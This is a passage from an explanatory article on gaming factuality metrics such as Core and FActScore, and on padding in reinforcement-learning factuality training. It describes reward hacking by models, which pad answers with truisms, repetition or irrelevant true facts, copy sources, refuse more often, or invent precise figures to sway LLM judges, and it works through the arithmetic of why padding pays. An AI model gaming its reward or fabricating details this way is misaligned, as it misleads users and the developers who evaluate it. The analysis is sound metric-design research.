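5. An optimizer selects the compatible set of subclaims with the greatest total weight.
6. The checker verifies only the selected subclaims.

The filter has to process all the subclaims together because decomposers usually work one sentence at a time and don't detect repeats. They also create repeats. FActScore's instructions, for example, encourage the model to break a sentence into a chain of progressively weaker claims, so even a concise answer can produce several versions of one fact.

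The optimization in step 5 is an integer program, meaning that its variables must be whole numbers. Here x_i is 1 if Core keeps subclaim s_i and 0 if it drops it. With w_i as the subclaim's weight, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i w_i x_i \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_i \in \{0,1\}, \\
& x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if } s_i \text{ entails } s_j \text{ or } s_j \text{ entails } s_i, \\
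& \sum_i (r - f_i)\,x_i \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The condition on pairs removes repetition. Two paraphrases entail each other, so Core can keep only one of them. It also can't keep both the pump's exact service date and a claim that gives only the month.

The condition with r guards against bad splitting by requiring that a share r of the selected subclaims be faithful, meaning that the original sentence entails them. The value f_i is 1 for a faithful subclaim and 0 for an unfaithful one. With r at 0.8, each faithful subclaim contributes −0.2 to the sum and each unfaithful one contributes 0.8, so four faithful subclaims offset one unfaithful one. This condition tests only whether the answer made the claim, and the checker decides whether the claim is true.

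### How Core weighs claims

With equal weights, the program would simply keep as many compatible claims as it could. To favor informative claims, Jiang and colleagues set the weight of a claim c to

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

where H is the list of bleached claims. This is the informativeness formula with H as the reader's background knowledge. For biographies, the list has nine templates: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody, and is a star. Fame isn't true of everyone, but putting it on the list gives vague praise a low weight. For other domains, a user can write a new list or have a language model write one.

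Core then needs a probability for each claim. Counting how often claims appear in a collection of texts wouldn't work well, partly because people seldom write down what is obvious. "Song Kang breathes" would look rare and therefore informative. Ordinary inference models don't give the right output either, since they sort pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction or neither. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one on data for *uncertain* inference, so that it estimates how probable one sentence is given another. Such models work best on short texts, so Core supplies the bleached claims one at a time and uses the lowest resulting weight:

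$$w(c) \approx \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl[-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr].$$

In other words, the weight depends on whichever single bleached claim makes c most likely.

Low weights alone don't get rid of truisms. The program adds up weights, so keeping any claim with a positive weight improves the total unless that claim excludes a better one. A truism with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and Core would keep it. Two adjustments deal with this. If an ordinary inference model finds that a bleached claim entails c, Core caps c's weight at zero. It then subtracts a small amount ε from every weight:

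$$\tilde w(c) = \begin{cases} -\epsilon & \text{if some } h \in H \text{ entails } c, \\ w(c) - \epsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A capped truism now has a slightly negative weight, so keeping it would normally lower the total. The paper describes this rule in words, but the formula in its appendix has the condition backwards and would cap informative claims instead.

By default, the *Core* software package gives every claim the same weight, so it removes repeated claims but doesn't test for triviality until the user turns on the informativeness weights. The project's sample code for turning them on omits the commas after most of the bleached templates, so Python would join eight of the nine into one long string.

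### Long claims against short ones

One of *Core*'s examples is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, which a decomposer might split into the chain below. The probabilities are illustrative, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Subclaim | Probability given the bleached claims | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
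| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Collins was a pilot | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Each claim entails all those below it, so Core can keep only one. With equal weights, the four claims would tie, and the program might keep "Collins was a pilot". With informativeness weights, it keeps the full claim, which entails the other three. The sentence then counts once toward factual precision instead of four times.

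This makes the score stricter about partial errors. If the answer had put the mission in 1968, the full claim would be false but the other three would still be true. The chain would score 75% under FActScore and 0% under Core.

Choosing is harder when a claim has separate parts. "He has excellent communication and interpersonal skills" entails a claim about each skill, but neither of those entails the other. Core can keep the compound claim c₁ alone or both parts, c₂ and c₃. Ignoring ε, it keeps the compound when

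$$P(c_1 \mid H) < P(c_2 \mid H)\,P(c_3 \mid H),$$

because the compound's weight then exceeds the sum of the parts' weights. The compound has to be less likely than it would be if the parts were independent. Communication and interpersonal skills tend to go together, so the parts should win. If each has a probability of 0.3 and the two together have 0.2, the parts weigh 2.4 in total and the compound only 1.6.

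The rule is useful against a model that lists every possible answer. Suppose an answer yields the subclaims "the coin lands heads", "the coin lands tails" and "the coin lands heads and tails". With equal weights, Core would keep the two single outcomes and the answer would score 50%, since one of them must be true. Under the rule, the compound claim has an enormous weight because it is nearly impossible, so Core keeps it instead and the answer scores 0%.

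However, this protection works only if the compound is one of the subclaims. If the model outputs "The coin landed heads" in one sentence and "The coin landed tails" in another, a decomposer that works sentence by sentence won't produce the compound. Core has no rule against selecting contradictory claims, so it would keep both, and the score would be 50% again.

### What the weights leave out

The weights determine which claims get checked, but they don't enter the final score. In an illustration in *Core*, a decomposer extracts nine subclaims about Adil Rami, eight of them supported. Core keeps four: he is a professional, he is a football player, he is a center-forward, and he is a member of a football squad. Only "center-forward" is false, so the score is 75%. The illustration gives that claim three plus signs for informativeness and the others one each. If the plus signs counted as weights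 in the score, it would be three out of six, or 50%.

Without the weights, a truism that narrowly passes the filter counts as much as the most informative fact in the answer. Including them would reduce this problem. Ten truisms, each with a probability of 0.95, have a combined weight of about 0.5, less than a quarter of the weight of "Collins was a pilot".

But irrelevant padding would raise a weighted score more than an unweighted one. Suppose an answer about the pump blames the wrong one of the four causes and adds seven true details, each with a probability of 0.01. The false diagnosis has a weight of 1.4, and each detail has a weight of 4.6. Seven of the eight claims are true, so the unweighted score is 87.5%, while the weighted score would be 96%.

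A score that adds up surprising true claims can also hide a loss of accuracy. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tested a score that gave a true claim more credit the less likely a panel of language models had thought it was. On a benchmark of neural-network designs, only 26% of the claims from a system optimized to please an LLM judge were true. The system still scored a gain of 1.04 with one panel, compared with 1.60 for a method based on measurement, so the study also required a minimum level of precision. Core avoids this particular failure because it measures the share of claims that are supported, and each false claim it keeps lowers that share.

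### Results against filler

The table gives the scores Jiang and colleagues report for Mistral's normal answers and for its two kinds of filler. Each cell gives the percentage without Core, then the percentage with it. SAFE checks claims against search results.

| Texts and measure | Normal | Truisms | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
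| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Geography, VERISCORE | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

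With Core, normal answers scored higher than filler in every row. The narrowest gap was on biographies with finer splitting, where truisms scored 43.6% and normal text 48.3%. Core also stopped filler from hiding errors. With the filter on, clean biographies scored 49.6% and corrupted ones 41.0%. Adding ten truisms raised the corrupted biographies' score only to 42.2%, and adding ten repetitive sentences raised it to 43.0%.

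Removing repetition can't by itself explain why the score for filler falls from 78.0% to 21.9%, because twenty paraphrases of a true fact, reduced to one claim, should still score 100%.

One likely reason is that paraphrases introduce errors. The sample text about the actress Kalki Koechlin repeats that she is Indian, and one version calls her "an Indian guy". That version entails that she is Indian and is more specific, so Core would tend to keep it and drop the correct ones. The repetitive models had also learned to list alternatives, most of which are false.

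Another possible reason is that answers with no claims left count as zero. This would help explain why GPT-2's truisms scored only 0.68% with Core, since more than 99% of their claims can't plausibly have been false. In a comparison of factuality methods by Amatya and colleagues, the treatment of empty answers changed one method's score on a set of general questions from 0.101, when they were given zero precision, to 0.781, when they were excluded. A near-zero Core score may therefore mean that the filter removed every claim, which is reasonable for an answer made of truisms but gives little evidence of whether the claims were true.

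The same ambiguity affects normal medical answers, whose average score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The filter may have correctly removed generic advice. If it deleted only true claims, it would have had to delete about 42% of all claims to lower the average that much. But the average would also have fallen that much if the filter had emptied one answer in seven and left the rest unchanged. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, and the second would be a serious fault in a measure meant for ordinary use.

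Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Core removes the right claims from normal text. They selected 40 of Mistral's answers, half of which had lost a large share of their claims and half a small share, and had one person rate them for repetition and triviality. The heavily filtered answers were slightly more repetitive (2.85 against 2.80) and somewhat more trivial (1.70 against 1.50). The researchers write that the removal rate "correlated well" with both qualities, but with one rater and twenty answers in each group, differences this small are weak evidence, especially for repetition.

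Filtering can greatly change the score of a single answer. The paper reproduces a normal text by Mistral about North Sentinel Island that yields 80 subclaims, including "The Sentinelese are a people" (twice) and fragments such as "Despite the risks". Filtering changed the text's factual precision by more than 80%, so a good average across many answers doesn't guarantee a stable score for each one.

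### Core on ordinary biographies

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) reports a larger test, which applied the filter to existing biographies by 12 language models, none of them trained to write filler. Core cut the average number of subclaims per biography by 45%, from 43.48 to 23.97, but the average FActScore fell only slightly, from 33.00% to 32.27%. The test isn't fully independent, because Wanner and Van Durme had also worked on Core.

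If the averages are treated as one pool, about 34% of the claims Core deleted from these biographies were supported, compared with 32% of those it kept. Redundancy must therefore have been spread almost evenly over true and false claims, so Core changes average precision little on text that was not written to game the metric.

Filtering with Core makes much more difference to the detail level. By the same rough calculation, it reduced the average number of supported subclaims from 14.3 to 7.7. A measure that rewards the number of supported claims, such as F1@K, would therefore give very different scores before and after filtering. Using F1@K with Core would stop an answer from reaching the target number K by repeating itself. It would also penalize answers that say too little, which Core alone doesn't do.

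Wanner and colleagues mainly studied decontextualization, which rewrites a claim so that it makes sense by itself. For example, "He was a director" might become "Quentin Tarantino was a director". Rewriting can introduce repetition by inserting the same background into many claims. Core lowered the FActScore from 44.60% to 40.89% when the team rewrote whole sentences before splitting them, and from 45.97% to 43.51% when they split first and then rewrote. Both drops are larger than the one for splitting without rewriting, as one would expect if some of the repeated background was true and had been counted several times.

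Core didn't catch all of this repetition. In one biography of Dr. Dre, it kept several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper." Core leaves duplicates in the score when its inference model misses an entailment, and it deletes distinct facts when the model wrongly predicts one.

### Repetition that survives

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core depends on its inference models and isn't guaranteed to stop every attack. They found that the choice of entailment model hardly mattered, since scores computed with three different models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But they tested this on normal answers by Mistral, which contained no tricky paraphrases on which the models might differ. Training a model against Core would reward wordings that the entailment model doesn't recognize as repeats.

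Even a perfect entailment model would miss some repetition, because claims can overlap without either one entailing the other. Suppose an answer contains five true facts and four false ones, all unrelated, for a precision of 56%. The model writing the answer can restate the five true facts as ten sentences, each combining a different pair. No pair entails another. If the decomposer keeps the pairs as subclaims, Core will select them over the single facts, because each fact contributes its weight to four pairs. Precision rises to ten out of fourteen, or 71%, with no new information in the answer. A decomposer that always splits sentences into single facts would prevent this, but those in common use often keep compound claims.

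*DailyReport* (2026), a later benchmark for systems that search the web and write reports, uses a language model to delete claims that convey the same fact in different words. If one claim covers another, the model is told to keep the more concise version unless it loses key information. This might catch overlaps that strict entailment misses. But the instructions also forbid merging a fact in the text with the same fact in a table, so a report can get credit twice for a fact by repeating it in a table.

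*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) penalizes repetition when the answer is split into subclaims. It gives a decomposition a uniqueness score of 0 if any subclaim repeats another, for example, if "Microsoft released an AI chatbot" and "Google released an AI chatbot" appear alongside a claim that combines them. This discourages the decomposer from creating chains like the one about Collins.

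Repetition can also be scored separately. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (2025), a system for writing long survey articles, reports "claim density", the number of unique claims divided by the number extracted. An answer that states one fact twenty times would have a density of 5%, whether the fact is true or false. Readers can't tell a short answer from a long, repetitive one using Core's single percentage, but they can if claim density is reported beside factual precision.

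A modest search found no direct comparison of these methods with Core or any experiment that used a Core-filtered score as a training reward. The attacks in *Core* came from models trained to write plain truisms and repetitions, so its results don't show how the filter would perform against a model trained to get past it.

### Truisms that survive

Core detects a truism only if a bleached claim entails it or makes it almost certain. The biography list would be little help with the pump. A suitable list might include the claims that the pump moves fluid, has moving parts and was running before it stopped. Even with that list, a model could add that the pump has a manufacturer or that someone installed it. If the inference model gives such a claim a probability of 0.95, its weight is 0.05, which is enough for Core to keep it when ε is 0.01. The checker will almost certainly find the claim supported.

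Raising ε would remove more truisms, but also more ordinary facts. A claim that doesn't conflict with a better one survives only if its probability is below e^(−ε). This cutoff is 0.99 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.61 when ε is 0.5. The higher setting would delete any claim to which the inference model assigns a probability above about 0.61, including true statements that a reader might want confirmed. For example, "The bearings are sound" is probable for most pumps, but it helps an engineer who is trying to rule out bearing wear.

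Core can also keep truisms to meet its faithfulness condition. Suppose r is 0.8 and the decomposer has produced a surprising claim that the answer never made. Core can keep that claim only if it also keeps four faithful ones. If the answer doesn't contain enough spare informative claims, truisms can make up the number at a penalty of only ε each, provided they don't conflict with the other selected claims. This follows from the integer program, but it may seldom matter in practice, since about 96% of subclaims in the experiments by Wanner and colleagues followed from the sentence they came from.

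### Surprising but irrelevant facts

The service date and part numbers in the padded pump answer are specific, distinct and hard to guess from general knowledge about pumps, so an accurate inference model should give them high weights. If the maintenance log supports them all, the answer scores 100% without any error in Core.

Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check for such cases. A language model judges whether the sentence that a claim came from is relevant, and Core multiplies the claim's informativeness weight by 1 if it is and by 0 if it isn't:

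$$\tilde w_{\mathrm{rel}}(c) = \mathrm{Rel}(\text{source sentence of } c) \cdot \tilde w(c).$$

As written, this gives an irrelevant claim a weight of exactly zero, so keeping or dropping it does not change the program's objective value. The *Core* package avoids the tie by subtracting ε after the multiplication.

The relevance check applies to whole sentences, so uninformative detail can easily pass by sharing a sentence with a relevant claim. "Cavitation stopped the pump, a CP-240 installed on 14 March 2019 and last serviced on 2 February" is clearly relevant to the engineer's question, so the model number and both dates would pass along with the diagnosis. Judging each subclaim separately would help with that sentence, but the judge would still have to decide what counts as relevant, since a part number from the failed pump is on topic even though it doesn't help identify the cause. The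 published results don't show how much the relevance check contributes on its own.

Other methods start with the facts a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents about the question, extracts a set of reference facts from them, and measures how many of the important ones the answer covers. *MAD-Fact* (2025) takes its reference facts from answers by several strong language models, merges the duplicates, and gives important facts more weight in the score. Under either method, an answer can't improve its coverage by adding a part number that isn't among the reference facts.

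However, these methods need a reliable reference. If the strong models pad their own answers, *MAD-Fact* may count some of that padding as facts worth including. Documents about the pump may also list every part and service date without explaining the failure, and the reference facts would then match the padded answer better than the correct diagnosis.

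## True but irrelevant detail in factuality training

Jiang and colleagues trained models to write the filler in the *Core* experiments. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe padding that appeared without such training. They wanted a model to make fewer false statements in long answers. In an early experiment, they asked it, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

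Those facts would be just as true if Wildes were any other immigration lawyer, so they don't help answer the question. A checker that tests one claim at a time would still find nearly all of them supported. Core would probably keep them too, unless its user had turned on the relevance check. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical in which a model answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article and scores very well on both accuracy and detail.

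### The training reward

The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no access to a search engine. For each of about 3,000 questions, they had the model write ten answers and kept the one with the highest factual precision. They fine-tuned the model on the kept answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other questions. The model wrote four answers to each, and the update favored those that scored above the average of the four.

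The factual part of the score came from VERISCORE, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so Chen and colleagues wrote a parallel version that takes less than five seconds. It counts the supported claims, F, and all extracted claims, T. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

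$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J,$$

and a malformed answer gets −1.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The extra 1 also slightly favors longer answers, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and 30 out of 30 scores 0.97. The λ term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. J, the relevance reward, is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one written by the original Llama model, and 0 otherwise.

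The prompt for the fine-tuning answers included an instruction to give "as many specific details and examples as possible", such as names, numbers and dates. But the fine-tuned model made fewer supported claims than the original, 17.5 per answer against 23.5, so the prompt alone can't explain the padding that came later.

### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms switched on and tested them on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original model's. A win rate above 50% means GPT-4o preferred the trained version more often than not.

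| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
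| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The version trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table, the second-highest detail level and the worst win rate. The researchers examined its answers and found that general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question had inflated both the precision and detail scores.

The unsupported claims suggest the same thing. Compared with the precision-only version, this one made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore true, in a model that usually got about 70% right, which suggests that it was adding facts that were easy to get right. With the relevance reward switched on, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so only about 71% of the additions were true,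 close to the model's usual rate. Perhaps the relevance reward pushed the model back toward the subject of the question, where mistakes are easier to make. These percentages are rough, because they come from subtracting the averages of separately trained models.

The detail reward is very unlikely to have caused the large increase in easy facts by itself. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. The table also gives only one result per setting, so some of the gap between those two versions may be chance.

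Chen and colleagues note that training on precision usually makes answers shorter, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Here, even the version trained only on precision gave more detailed answers. A model can raise precision by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe ones, and which it learns may depend on its starting point.

The team chose the version with precision and relevance as its main model, so the final reward contains no explicit payment for detail. They report that its detail level is 23% above the original model's. (The original's figures for the six sets actually average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.)

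### Why padding pays

Consider an illustrative answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, close to the trained models' averages. The model could add 30 true claims that have nothing to do with the question. The precision term would rise from 30/41 to 60/71, a gain of 0.113. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the detail term would gain

$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{61}{31} \approx 0.068.$$

With μ at 0.1, the answer can lose at most 0.1 on relevance, so it gains 0.081 overall even if the judge detects the padding and rejects it.

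Suppose the model writes three unpadded answers that the judge accepts and one padded answer that it rejects. The padded answer scores 0.061 above the group's average and the others each score 0.020 below it, so the update makes padding more likely.

Removing the detail reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because the 0.113 gained on precision is still more than the 0.1 lost with the judge's approval. It does raise the number of irrelevant facts the model needs to make up for that loss, from 14 with λ at 0.1 to 25 with λ at 0.

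The expected loss from adding filler is often less than 0.1. J is either 0 or 1, so filler can't lower it for an answer that would already lose the comparison. An answer that is much better than the original model's may still win with some filler.

A larger μ would help. Without a detail reward, adding true claims can raise the precision term by at most 1 − F/(T+1), which is 0.268 for this answer. If the judge always caught the padding, any μ above 0.268 would make padding lower the total reward here. A detail reward removes that ceiling, because the logarithm grows without limit and enough true filler will outweigh any fixed μ. But a large μ would train the model mainly to satisfy the judge. The published experiments cover only μ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

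### How far to trust the relevance reward

The judge used in training was the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It wrote its own answer to the question and then decided whether that or the trained model's answer was better. Its instructions were to choose the response that followed the user's instructions more closely and was of higher quality, without checking any facts. They didn't mention relevance. An invented detail about Leon Wildes could therefore help win the comparison while lowering precision only slightly. A model could also learn whatever style the judge favors.

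GPT-4o's verdicts guard against this to some extent, since a trick that works on a small judge may not work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human validation, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. They don't report how many claims were off topic. The win rate is only indirect evidence of irrelevance, because it reflects every feature of an answer that might affect GPT-4o's verdict.

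Results on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified questions, suggest that the main model may still pad its answers. The trained model made 20.2 supported claims per answer, compared with 7.8 for the original model and 10.9 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The trained model's precision was 54.8%, compared with 22.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Yet GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 47.1% of the time, and this was the only one of the six question sets on which the trained model lost to the original.

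The 8-billion-parameter model probably left out what it hadn't learned and filled the space with facts about something broader, as it had with Leon Wildes. It is unlikely to have learned nearly twice as much about these subjects as a model more than 80 times its size. This is a guess from the totals, and the low win rate could instead be because GPT-4o favored the confident fabrications in the original model's answers.

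One answer that the team presents as a success contains milder padding. Asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model leaves out such inventions, but it gives the hospital's founding year and address twice each and adds that "Bellevue is equipped to handle emergency situations". Most readers would prefer this filler to the inventions, but the example shows that an answer can improve on the original and still contain padding.

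### Choosing the facts in advance

A developer can also decide before training which facts deserve credit. Researchers at Baidu took this approach in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in September 2025. They prepared a checklist for each question:

1. The untrained model answers the question eight times.
2. A language model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
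3. A checker compares the claims with Wikipedia and keeps those it finds supported.
4. A language model removes duplicates and keeps only claims that are essential and highly relevant to the question.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to 11 checklist items. Training uses three rewards. The recall reward is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. The second reward is the share it states correctly out of only the items it either states or contradicts. The truthfulness reward is the average score from a separate model that estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, without searching for evidence. The preferred weights were one quarter for each of the two checklist rewards and one half for truthfulness.

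For a question about Leon Wildes, the fourth step should remove facts about immigration law from the checklist, so stating them would add nothing to recall. But the truthfulness reward is an average over all claims, including those not on the checklist, so safe filler raises it just as it raises precision. Suppose an answer has ten claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.7. Adding ten truisms that score 0.99 raises the average to 0.845, which adds about 0.07 to the reward after weighting. Stating one more of 11 checklist items adds only about 0.02 through recall. If the untrained model knows little about Wildes, the checklist might contain only his profession, and a single sentence would achieve full recall.

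The Baidu team also penalized length, but the penalty began at 850 tokens (words or word fragments). The trained model's responses levelled off at around 700, so they could include some filler without being penalized for length.

When a version was trained only on the truthfulness reward, which is an average of this kind, its precision rose from 68.5% to 79.3% on LongFact, a question set that Chen and colleagues also used. Its recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, rose slightly from 0.614 to 0.633. But GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this version's problems to excessive caution. That fits its results on another benchmark, where recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369, but on LongFact it stated at least as many supported facts as before. Meta's precision-only model showed a similar combination of higher precision,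 no loss of detail and a poor win rate. With the preferred weights, the win rate on LongFact was 94.6%, so the checklist evidently restored something the judge valued.

The same experiments also suggest that rewarding detail isn't always a mistake. The Baidu team trained one model on FActScore alone and another on FActScore plus the number of claims. On LongFact, GPT-4.1 preferred the first to its starting model 29.6% of the time, and the second 70.3% of the time. At Meta, adding a detail reward to a precision reward had lowered the win rate. One difference is that training on FActScore alone had left the Baidu model's level of detail almost unchanged, so it may still have had useful facts to add, whereas training on precision alone had already made the Meta model more detailed. GPT-4.1 may also favor longer answers more than Meta's judge did. Neither study counted off-topic claims, so it's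 difficult to tell which explanation is right.

The Baidu paper includes an example about another lawyer, Amal Clooney. Asked who she is, the trained model wrote a much longer answer than the untrained one, and the researchers say the longer answer contained fewer errors. Unlike the answer about Wildes, it stays on the subject. But several of its eight numbered points would fit almost any prominent human rights lawyer, including the statement that she "often speaks at international forums, conferences, and universities". The checklist doesn't penalize such statements, and the truthfulness reward probably favors them.

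### Later attempts to stop the dilution of errors

True filler raises an answer's precision by lowering the share of its claims that are false. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a factual reward of 1 if every claim in the answer was supported and 0 otherwise, so adding true filler to an answer containing an error could not raise its factual reward.

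Their models made fewer claims after training. For one with 4 billion parameters, the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact and from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies. In a human evaluation, the trained 4-billion-parameter models refused about 30% of the biography questions. This happened even though the reward included a penalty of up to 0.2 for low information density. An LLM judge applied the full penalty to an answer that "sufficiently answers the question with no extra details", so the informative answer about the pump might have incurred it.

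If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, a ten-claim answer has a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and a twenty-claim answer has a 36% chance. The ten extra claims therefore lower the reward by 0.24 on average, more than the whole density penalty, which is why the penalty wasn't enough. Adding truisms would lower the reward far less because they are almost certain to pass, so the density reward could still encourage padding if the judge wrongly counted truisms as rich detail. Wang and colleagues don't report that happening.

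Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried to improve precision by removing doubtful claims. They used VERISCORE to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in the final answer that came from an unreliable step. GPT-5 wasn't allowed to add new information, and in a check of 1,000 examples, the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of the revised answers. Average factuality rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. Models trained on these revisions learn from examples that gained precision without gaining facts. However, a true but irrelevant fact about immigration law would survive the revision, because GPT-5 targeted only unreliable material.

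Luo and colleagues also trained models on a VERISCORE reward, citing Chen and colleagues for the method. The average F1@K score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell by about half a point for two smaller Qwen models. F1@K gives credit for correct but irrelevant facts, so these results can't show whether the padding returned.

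The closest match to the Meta findings comes from systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to maximize the share of its sentences that the documents supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9% on one set of questions, mainly because the model learned to copy from the documents. The proportion of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

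Penalties shifted the problem from copying to refusals and vacuous sentences. When the researchers penalized copying, the model declined 64.5% of the questions, and the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior kept copying near the original level, but refusals more than doubled and the share of vacuous sentences rose to 28.5%.

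Their remedy scores sentences individually. The credit for a sentence s is

$$r_s = A_s \, V_s \, \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p_s}{\ln 0.5}\right\},$$

where A_s is 1 if less than half of the sentence consists of copied passages and V_s is 1 if the sentence isn't vacuous. Otherwise each is 0. The checker's probability that the documents support the sentence is p_s, so the last factor is zero up to a probability of 0.5 and rises to 1 at certainty. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in eight answers to the same question. A true sentence can no longer make up for a false one in the same answer, because the false one gets no credit either way.

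Across four models and five sets of questions, this method reduced the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and increased the number of such sentences that were supported by a median of 46%. It also reduced vacuous sentences and refusals. Removing the vacuity test from the 9-billion-parameter model's training raised its share of vacuous sentences from 13.3% to 19.1%. The study also used human annotators, which Chen and colleagues did not. Annotators found 24.8% of the trained Llama model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the original. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the new method's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest.

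The method doesn't test for relevance, although the retrieved documents limit how far the model can stray from the topic. Supported sentences increased by 46%, while coverage of the reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. This doesn't prove that the new sentences were padding, because some of them replaced copied ones. But if the documents include the pump's maintenance log, a model can get as much credit for stating the bearing's part number in its own words as for naming the cause.

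## Invented detail and judges that favor concreteness

The facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes were at least true. A model that doesn't know why a pump failed can also make up its evidence:

> Cavitation stopped the pump. Inlet pressure fell to 0.38 bar at 06:37, and a 2021 survey of 412 failures traced 83% of them to pressures below 0.4 bar.

Suppose the pressure, the time and the survey are made up. The answer then has false precision, meaning that invented figures, names or citations make it look specific. These details make the diagnosis look like a finding when it may be only a guess.

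An invented figure takes no more effort to write than a real one. To check this answer, the engineer would have to find the pressure log and then search for a survey that doesn't exist, and not finding the survey wouldn't prove it was made up. Automatic checking against search results, as in VERISCORE, can also be slow, and an LLM judge without a search tool can't look anything up.

Developers may therefore check only some details, or none. Suppose an invented detail adds b to the score if nobody checks it and subtracts c if someone does, and each detail has a probability v of being checked. Inventing it pays on average when

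$$(1-v)\,b > v\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad v < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If the penalty is four times the gain, inventing details raises the expected score unless the developer checks at least one detail in five. This assumes that b is positive, meaning that the judge gives higher scores to answers with unchecked details.

### Concreteness bias

Some LLM judges favor responses with concrete detail. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) call this concreteness bias in *OffsetBias* and define it as the tendency "to assign greater credibility to responses with specific details", such as citations, numbers and complex terminology. They identified it by running six LLM judges on existing test sets, looking for patterns in the judges' mistakes, and testing each suspected pattern on more examples.

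The team then assembled 80 test pairs covering six biases. Each pair has a correct answer and a wrong one with the feature that judges seemed to favor. The team edited the pairs until all its members agreed on which answer was right. In pairs that don't test for length bias, neither answer is more than twice as long as the other, because an earlier measurement had suggested that length starts to sway judges beyond that ratio.

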